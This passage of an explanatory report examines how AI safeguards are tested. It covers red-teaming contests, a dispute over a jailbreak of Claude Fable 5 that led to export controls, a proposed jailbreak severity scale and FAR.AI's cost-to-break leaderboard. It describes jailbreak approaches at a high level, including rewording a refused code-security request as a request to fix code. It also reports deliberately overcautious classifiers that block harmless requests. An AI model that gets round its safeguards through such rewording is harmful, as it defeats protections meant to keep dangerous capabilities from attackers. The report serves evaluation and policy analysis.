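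Their criticism of crowds also applies to competitions, where people with about half an hour go for whatever is easy to break and may leave harder targets untested. The figures from 2023 fit this pattern. The hidden credit card number and the faulty sums, which people could each manage with one message on any of the models, drew 23% of all conversations, while misinformation about citizens' rights, which could change how somebody votes or defends himself in court, drew less than 2%. An artist who watched the event argued in Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming* that the points and the time limit rewarded speed and familiar attacks, so anyone who tried to invent a new one was likely to lose.

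Gray Swan's contests lasted weeks, and in 2025 it paid for breaking each model in each scenario and for being first, which gave people a reason to attempt the hard ones. Total successes are still a poor measure of how much a contest has found, and the number of distinct methods would be more informative. In the indirect injection contest, one person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks. The organisers had removed exact duplicates, but a copy with a few words changed counted as a new success. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may be the same one repeated.

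Another complaint is that contests test too small a part of the product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red teaming has narrowed to technical weaknesses in models, whereas older red teaming tested whether a whole plan or system would work. The Arena's scores provide little information about account bans or monitoring, on which a developer may rely heavily. They also don't show whether the developer repairs the weaknesses found. According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), Cattell thinks that AI security should aim "to make any such break expensive and short lived". A contest gives a rough idea of how much effort a break takes, but someone would have to retry the same attacks later to find out how long they kept working.

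These objections matter far more when a model passes than when it fails. If an entrant gets an agent to leak a patient's records, that shows the agent can leak records, however odd the prizes or the sponsors' choice of scenarios. If nobody succeeds, readers learn only that these entrants did not find a way with the time and rewards they had. The Swiss voting contest and the first five days of Anthropic's public demo had the same limitation.

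A good score is also weaker evidence if the best attackers stop entering. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, clever entrants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have become much more robust since then. Attacking agents also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but only because the company has worked hard to keep them.

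Developers are starting to automate attacks on their own models. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that common robustness tests have become too easy for its latest models, and that it has trained an AI system to attack its models because its existing red-teaming methods could not keep up. Public contests still depend on people, so a lower success rate in the next one could mean that the models have improved or that the best attackers did not enter. Organisers could help readers tell the difference by reporting how many experienced entrants took part and how long they spent, and by including an older model whose weaknesses are already known.

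## The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Contest organisers decide in advance what counts as a break. Nobody had agreed on a definition when researchers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Based on what was apparently the same report, the US government thought the finding serious enough to restrict the product, while Anthropic thought it showed routine work that weaker models could also do. The public could not read the report, and nobody could use Fable for almost three weeks.

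### What Anthropic claimed at the launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which was open only to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Whether Fable was safe to sell to everyone therefore depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

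Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, published the same day, describes cybersecurity safeguards modelled on the latest Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic had tested in its bounties. When the safeguards block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made Fable's safeguards overcautious and expected them to activate in fewer than 5% of sessions.

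Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It defined a universal jailbreak as any method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one is compatible with a rate of one every 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work for one person. That much work would deter a casual user but not a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

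The other tests are more informative. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. The comparison is useful because a less protected product did badly on the same test. But Anthropic ran the test itself and described most of the tasks as simple.

Testers had also found narrower ways around Fable's safeguards. Bounty participants found two jailbreaks that each worked only on a particular task. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, put Opus 4.8 behind an earlier version of the safeguards and, after five days, got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The AI Security Institute took a few hours to create a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, and about two days to extend it to tasks with several steps, though it never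 completed a full attack. Anthropic disclosed in the launch announcement that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. The institute warned against comparing Fable with other models by how long the jailbreak took, because it had worked in a short window with newly adapted methods.

Anyone who read past the headline claim therefore knew on 9 June that skilled people could get past the safeguards for some purposes.

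### The first outside attacks

Within about two days, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed Fable's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained general information anyone could find. It added that a user who coaxes the model into continuing after a refusal has not disabled the classifiers, which are separate systems.

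This is plausible, since Opus 4.8 answers when the classifiers are triggered, and someone might mistake its answer for a successful attack on Fable 5. But Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product, and readers had little besides its word as evidence of which model produced each answer.

0DIN, which runs a bounty for AI flaws and sells a tool for scanning models, also tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable before the shutdown. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of them worked on Fable, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Hall stresses that 11 is a minimum because the shutdown cut the testing short. 0DIN gets more business when companies worry about jailbreaks.

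Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or describe what the 11 jailbreaks made Fable do, so readers can't tell from the count whether any of them was dangerous. The drop from 91 to 11 is more useful, even if the shortened test accounts for part of it, because it favours Anthropic and comes from a company with a commercial reason to emphasise failures.

### The order of 12 June

On the afternoon of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable or Mythos. The order, an export control, covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government had never before used such powers to restrict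 an AI model.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's full cyber abilities. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. CyberScoop reports that the government also reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done.

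The researchers worked for Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. An unnamed source told the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the source was right, the government had more than one reason to act, so the severity of its order is a poor guide to how serious the jailbreak was.

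In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, known flaws, and had found that other public models could identify them too. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, almost no company could release a new model. The AI Security Institute broke every system it tested up to the end of 2025, which supports that argument.

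### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, appears to be the only outside expert who read the research paper before the controls ended. Anthropic gave her the paper, and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

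Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, describes the paper in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris says this was not a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing are what defenders do every day and what they most need an AI model for.

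Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, gives a slightly different account of her view, in which she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. That version is easier to defend. Fable refused one request and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded it, which fits the ordinary definition of a jailbreak. This does not establish whether the jailbreak gave anyone a dangerous ability.

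More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Moussouris, who signed an open letter making the same request, acknowledged that the colleagues who shared her view had not yet read the paper. Their support is good evidence that professionals thought the order would hurt defenders, but it is not evidence of what Fable had done.

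On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a fuller account than its first statement, that Fable had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had left this out. A script that tests a repair may work by triggering the original flaw, so this code could be what Moussouris described as a test. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Many less capable models could also find the same flaws.

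These comparisons are strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They don't show how much the method could have unlocked, because the researchers had used it on flaws that weaker models could also find. Someone would have had to test the method on flaws that other models miss to learn whether it also unlocked Mythos's rarer abilities, and Anthropic did not report doing so.

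### How Fable came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for selected American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited the negotiations with "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases Fable may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which partly confirms Moussouris's prediction that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful to defenders.

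The 99% figure concerns a method that Anthropic had already studied and trained against. A company with weak safeguards could probably block one known method too, so the figure is little help in judging how Fable would do against a new one.

Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Unlike the British institute, whose caveats are on record in its own words, CAISI does not appear to have published a statement. The public therefore has only Anthropic's summary, which doesn't describe the tests, the hours spent or any reservations.

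CAISI may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to its findings. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If Anthropic summarised the researchers' opinion fairly, that opinion is awkward for the government, because the department that restricted Fable employed testers who thought highly of the safeguards Fable already had.

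Secondhand accounts soon made the endorsement sound stronger. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, said that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, though Anthropic had not claimed any such verification.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Fable's classifiers aim to block clearly dangerous requests, such as those for ransomware, and ambiguous ones that could help either an attacker or a defender. As a precaution, they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

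Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far past this boundary they get. A *minor* jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous zone, but not in the dangerous core. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable as minor.

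With these distinctions, most of what the two sides said can be true at once. Someone had got past Fable's safeguards, as Sacks said, and no one had found a universal jailbreak, as Anthropic said. If the government made a mistake, it was treating the bypass as strong evidence that the safeguards were weak. Nearly every product has minor jailbreaks, including well-protected ones, so finding one should barely change a reader's opinion. A universal jailbreak found within three days of launch would have been much stronger evidence of weak safeguards.

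Anthropic's verdict on the Amazon case is still open to question. A few days after the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers are supposed to stop. The list includes developing exploits, under "high-risk dual use", and Fable had written a simple exploit demonstration. The list allows Fable to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but it makes no similar exception for exploits. Under that list, Anthropic could have classified the demonstration as a small narrow break.

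The meaning of "universal" also changed. On 9 June it described a method that lets people use the model as if it had no safeguards, and by 12 June it described one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A method that defeated all the cybersecurity safeguards but none of the biology ones would clearly be universal under the second definition, but arguably not under the first.

### A severity scale

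Together with the list, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating such findings, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raters ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
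| Ease of weaponisation | How hard is it to turn the method into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the method? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

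Raters may raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix it soon, but they may not lower it. That rule stops a company from playing down a result after adding up the scores, although the company could still score itself leniently on each axis.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples. One example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and one of CJS-0 is a harmless version of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials.

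Another example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many programs use. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model in December 2021 and getting it to find the flaw when no other tool could. That jailbreak would be severe. The same jailbreak with the same output would rate CJS-0 today, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were sound, the Amazon finding would also get zero for capability gain and so rate CJS-0, even though the method took very little skill. Anthropic thus responded to the dispute by proposing a scale that would support its own position, though that doesn't make the scale wrong. Someone deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak should consider whether attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, because if they can, blocking one model achieves little.

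The scale is much less suitable for judging whether a product resists abuse. If a method defeated all of Fable's cyber safeguards, its level would fall once other companies released equally capable models with no protection, even though Fable's safeguards had not improved. If several companies sold models that were equally dangerous and equally easy to jailbreak, each could point to the others to keep its own scores down. The discoverability score also depends partly on whether whoever found the method keeps it secret. A jailbreak can therefore receive a low level because it adds little danger at the moment, even if the safeguard it defeated is very weak.

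### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, all of which have an interest in how the public judges AI products. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running the system that rates their own flaws, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets security standards, to run it. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's project for scoring AI flaws, so he also has an interest in who runs the scale.

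He also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. For years organisations used those scores to decide which flaws to repair first, though the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. Anthropic's scale has a similar gap. The same jailbreak matters much more if the model can control a company's servers than if it answers customers' questions about deliveries.

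CNAS wants the government, through CAISI and the National Security Agency, to take in reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and rate it. It proposes four axes of its own: how many kinds of request the method works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people can obtain it, and whether it works only for single questions or also for an agent's long tasks. Anthropic's scale does not rate the last of these separately, even though that was the main limit on what the British institute achieved against Fable.

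Government agencies have no product to sell and can keep a working jailbreak secret. But the government was one of the two sides in this dispute, and Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over another matter. And if CAISI can't publish its evaluations, the public would learn no more from its ratings than it did in June.

A jailbreak's score can depend as much on the scale as on who does the scoring. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with 40% of the score based on how many companies and models a method works against. A jailbreak that worked only on Fable would lose most of those points, even if it unlocked everything Mythos can do.

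An independent clearinghouse like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be better placed than either side in this dispute to score the attack. Whoever does the scoring should reproduce the attack and publish the score on each axis with reasons, which is possible without revealing the method. In June, that would have given people specific claims to debate. Anthropic could have claimed a capability gain of zero and listed the models it had tried, and the government could have accepted that or named a task on which Fable did better.

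### The reporting channel and later versions

When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks without signing a non-disclosure agreement. It also promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels day and night, and said it would start work on a stopgap as soon as it confirmed the most severe kind of jailbreak.

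The reporting channel is evidence of good safeguards only if the public learns what people report through it. The scale would make this fairly easy, because Anthropic could publish the number of reports at each level and how long it took to fix the problems.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for that version says the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", and links to the draft scale. In June Anthropic had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The new claim may be weaker, because a universal jailbreak that takes great skill to use, and that a trusted tester keeps secret, would score low on two of the scale's four axes and might not reach CJS-4.

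Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Less than three months earlier, in June, the government had taken action after Amazon's researchers got Fable to do this against its rules. Moussouris and Anthropic could reasonably see the change as confirming that the work was never very dangerous. It also means that getting the model to find flaws would no longer count as a jailbreak, so a fall in jailbreaks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would not necessarily mean stronger safeguards. Anthropic says the new version raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, and that its safeguards should otherwise block the same risky requests.

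At the end of November, Anthropic's website still described the severity scale as an early draft.

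## Outside tests of what it costs to break a model

Both sides in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 argued about whether someone had really broken the safeguards. Most products' safeguards can be broken. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to late 2025, so testing only whether a product can be broken doesn't help people choose between products. Outside testers have therefore started to measure how much effort a break takes. The institute counts the hours an expert needs, and the research group FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars.

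### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025 the institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak working on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well on requests for help with biological misuse. The institute counts a jailbreak as successful only if it extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

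The two times measure somewhat different work. On the first system, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of discovering it. On the second, the expert had to invent a new method.

The comparison also covers only one pair of systems in biology, one of the best-defended subjects. The institute saw much less progress at some companies and outside biology, and it warned that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on what one measures. Systems of about the same age also differ a lot. Xander Davies, who leads such tests at the institute, said in a talk that his team needed about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). The institute did not name the two systems it compared, so readers can't tell whether the 40-fold rise reflects one company's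 improvement or a difference in how carefully two companies protect their systems.

A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Using data from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, the institute found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much a company spends on building and testing them.

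Customers can't use these results to choose a product, because the UK AI Security Institute published them without naming the products. Until then, it had mainly shared its findings within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its later results name Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but they concern cyber-attacks, so they don't extend the comparison in biology.

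### Four named models, 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, names every model it ranks. To build it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques because companies tend to block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, then combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software picked 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

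The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyber-attacks. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, on the full 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as universal, even if it failed in the other four domains.

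An AI model graded the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The published counts of successful attacks are therefore probably too low.

| Model | Plain requests answered (of 360) | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks that were universal (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
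|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The first column shows the results when the researchers made each request up to ten times without a jailbreak. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one of the 360 requests, so a member of the public who typed in dangerous questions would have thought them equally safe. But 249 of the attacks broke Gemini, and none broke GPT-5.6 Sol.

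The conditions were nearly identical for all four models. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three, and it ran the first round on Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol with less reasoning effort. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so the lower effort should have made these two models easier to break, yet they did best.

Software drew 1,000 of the attacks at random, so probability calculations are more reliable here than for a hacking contest. Of these random attacks, 1.8% were universal on Gemini and none were on Fable. If Fable had been as weak as Gemini, the chance of finding none would be less than one in ten million. This is very strong evidence that Fable resists this kind of attack better than Gemini does.

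It is much weaker evidence that no such attack would work on Fable. The 67 techniques can produce more than 100 million combinations. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%, or about 300,000 working combinations.

### Where the dollar figures come from

The simplest way to calculate a price is to divide the money spent on testing by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also make a more elaborate estimate, which is roughly:

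cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The cost estimate is for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it does badly, and otherwise tests it on about 100 requests to make sure it is reliable, stopping at the first success. The estimate is higher if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. For this attacker, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs between $307 and $581.

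Those ranges leave out biology, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. But its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain. Someone who read only the post could conclude that Grok would reliably help with a biological weapon for $58, although none of the 1,500 attacks made it do so.

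The post also puts the price of breaking Grok in cyber at $24 and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain. But by the more elaborate estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The ranking of the models is much steadier than these details. Grok stayed the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest when the researchers moved the 75% threshold anywhere between 60% and 90%, and when they changed the attacker's other habits.

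For Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI says a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000 to find in this way. That figure was calculated with the rule of three, not measured, and the technical report gives the same $14,200 wherever no attack succeeded, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. It therefore can't show whether Fable is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better protected in biology than Grok. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations and they had all failed, the figure would have been about ten times as high for the same products.

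Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much. That claim is too strong, because the formula estimates an average cost and some attackers get lucky. If the average were exactly $14,200 and each try had the same chance of success, about one attacker in ten would succeed for less than $1,500.

The formula also makes the cost of breaking a model depend on what the developer charges. If Google doubled its prices, Gemini would become twice as expensive to break without any change to its safeguards. This probably matters little for the present ranking, since breaking Gemini cost nearly five times as much as breaking Grok mainly because working attacks were 3.5 times rarer against Gemini. But a very cheap model could look less resistant to attack than it is, and an expensive one more resistant.

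The estimate also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and pays nothing for labour. FAR.AI says the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

### What developers report about themselves

Companies' own tests can make the same kind of product look much safer. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, reported results for an earlier model in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of a set of forbidden requests. When xAI added jailbreaks to the requests, the figure fell to 2%. With reasoning off, the model answered 5% of the requests without jailbreaks and none with them.

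An attacker would have done better to ask plainly. Perhaps the model had learned to recognise those particular jailbreaks and treated them as a warning sign. Attacks that work less well than a plain request barely test whether a product can resist a competent attacker.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April 2026, describes a test with an internal collection of jailbreak templates, each consisting of a single message. It concludes that the model "refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode", even under attack. Three months later FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5. The models are different, so part of the contrast may be real. But FAR.AI also found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, and the two kinds of result could easily both be true of one model.

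Suppose a developer tries 1,000 jailbreak templates, of which 20 work on every request and 980 never work. The developer can accurately report that the model answers 2% of requests under attack, but an attacker who finds one of the 20 can get an answer to any request. FAR.AI looked for templates that work on every request.

The tests differed in other ways. FAR.AI's attacks could include follow-up messages, and its requests concerned only weapons and hacking, while xAI's set for Grok 4.1 covered requests that broke xAI's safety policy. xAI chose the requests and jailbreaks for its test and used another AI model to grade the answers. A weakly protected model could pass a test like this, so the score should barely change a reader's opinion of Grok 4.1's protections. The score would be more useful if xAI also published the success rate of its single best attack.

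### What FAR.AI did not try

FAR.AI could have made its test harder for the models. It left out attacks that adjust themselves to the model's responses, which cost more to run but can work especially well on the best-protected models. It also held back some other attacks. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to the notes to his interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

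Even that may be optimistic, since the AI Security Institute often needed only hours to find its universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,500 attacks. The results may differ because OpenAI fixed what the institute found, or because the institute's experts can adapt their attacks as they go. Either way, someone might still be able to break the model in an afternoon, despite the figure of "more than $14,000".

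Expertise mattered even within FAR.AI's test. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. On Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker with the red-teamer's experience would spend far less on failed attempts than one would expect from the headline prices.

The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. A jailbreak can make a model less accurate, and one study found accuracy fell by as much as 92%. But according to the podcast notes, more recent research at Anthropic found this loss almost disappears in newer models. Timm and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody should rely on lost accuracy for protection.

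The price of finding a jailbreak is also a poor guide to how much harm it could do. A jailbreak that costs $50 to find may only unlock information from a school textbook, while one that costs $50,000 may be worth the price to a criminal gang. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale with criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft.

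Finally, a product can be hard to break because it refuses too much, like the prototype in Anthropic's first bounty. Fable's outer safeguards blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before the model began to answer. But Gleave says they also intervened when he asked how sake is fermented, and passed the question to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index meant to measure both how well models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, and how well they still answer harmless ones. Any price for breaking a model is more informative with a score of that kind beside it.

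### FAR.AI's ties to the developers

FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it also tests models for the companies it ranks. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its account of its own work, reports that OpenAI and Google made fixes in response to its red teaming of GPT-5 and a test it designed to see whether models will try to persuade people. This work could distort the leaderboard even without favouritism, because these companies, like the Arena's sponsors, can prepare their next models for attacks they have already seen.

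Google still got a bad result despite the working relationship, and another tester's results point the same way. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) reports that, in F5's own tests that August, Fable 5 entered its ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 sells security products, so it has reasons to publicise weak models, but no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to SpaceXAI.

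FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted copy of its report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix their safeguards. Gleave says that, in general, developers react very differently to his group's findings. One will say of a serious universal jailbreak, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treats the same kind of finding as its highest priority. He does not name the companies in the notes, and readers have only his side of these conversations.

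### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the techniques in FAR.AI's collection reliably produces usable help with cyber-attacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues say that developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use.

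*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare across models. FAR.AI's standard is a modest start on filling that gap. FAR.AI released the standard and the results together, so outsiders can't be sure that it set the pass threshold before seeing the results. But the results were so lopsided that a slightly different threshold would not have changed who passed.

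FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure, but failing means it lacks protection its rivals already have. The same reasoning applies to the prices. A non-expert can understand and use the fact that "someone broke this for $58", and the test's limited range doesn't make it less worrying. "More than $14,000" mostly reflects how long FAR.AI kept trying, though it looks like the same kind of fact. It would be clearer to say "1,500 known attacks failed", which people are unlikely to mistake for a guarantee.

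A buyer can therefore reasonably rule out a product that is cheap to break. A government worried about terrorism can't take comfort in some models being expensive to break, since an attacker can choose whichever capable model is cheapest. The first leaderboard also omitted the easiest targets, *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. A company can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so the price of breaking such a model would be close to permanent.

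### Newer versions

An estimate of what it costs to break a hosted model can go out of date with the next release, and the newer model is not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 fixed the biology weaknesses that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3, where ten attacks had been universal. In the other four domains, it was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3 or easier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had already withstood all the attacks.

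LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* says that Grok 4.6 was the only model the company tested that both refused more than half of the disguised dangerous biology requests and answered more than half of the routine ones. This result is encouraging, but the test did not cover the domains where FAR.AI found the worst gaps in the earlier Grok 4.5.

Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry in Gray Swan's November tests. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 6.2% chance of succeeding. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been far stronger in biology than in chemistry when FAR.AI tested it. The two organisations used different attacks and definitions of a break, so the results don't prove that Google's biology safeguards got worse, but they do suggest that a buyer shouldn't assume the new model kept the old one's strength in biology.

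## AI companies' regular figures on misuse

Outside testers can estimate how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, but only the company that runs the model can see what its customers do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on this every six months. Most count only the misuse the company caught and, like Meta's proactive rate, leave out what it missed. Occasionally the companies estimate how common a problem is among all conversations or users.

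### Eleven million bans

In July, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The first figure in the series, for the second half of 2024, was 1.1 million (Anthropic, 2025).

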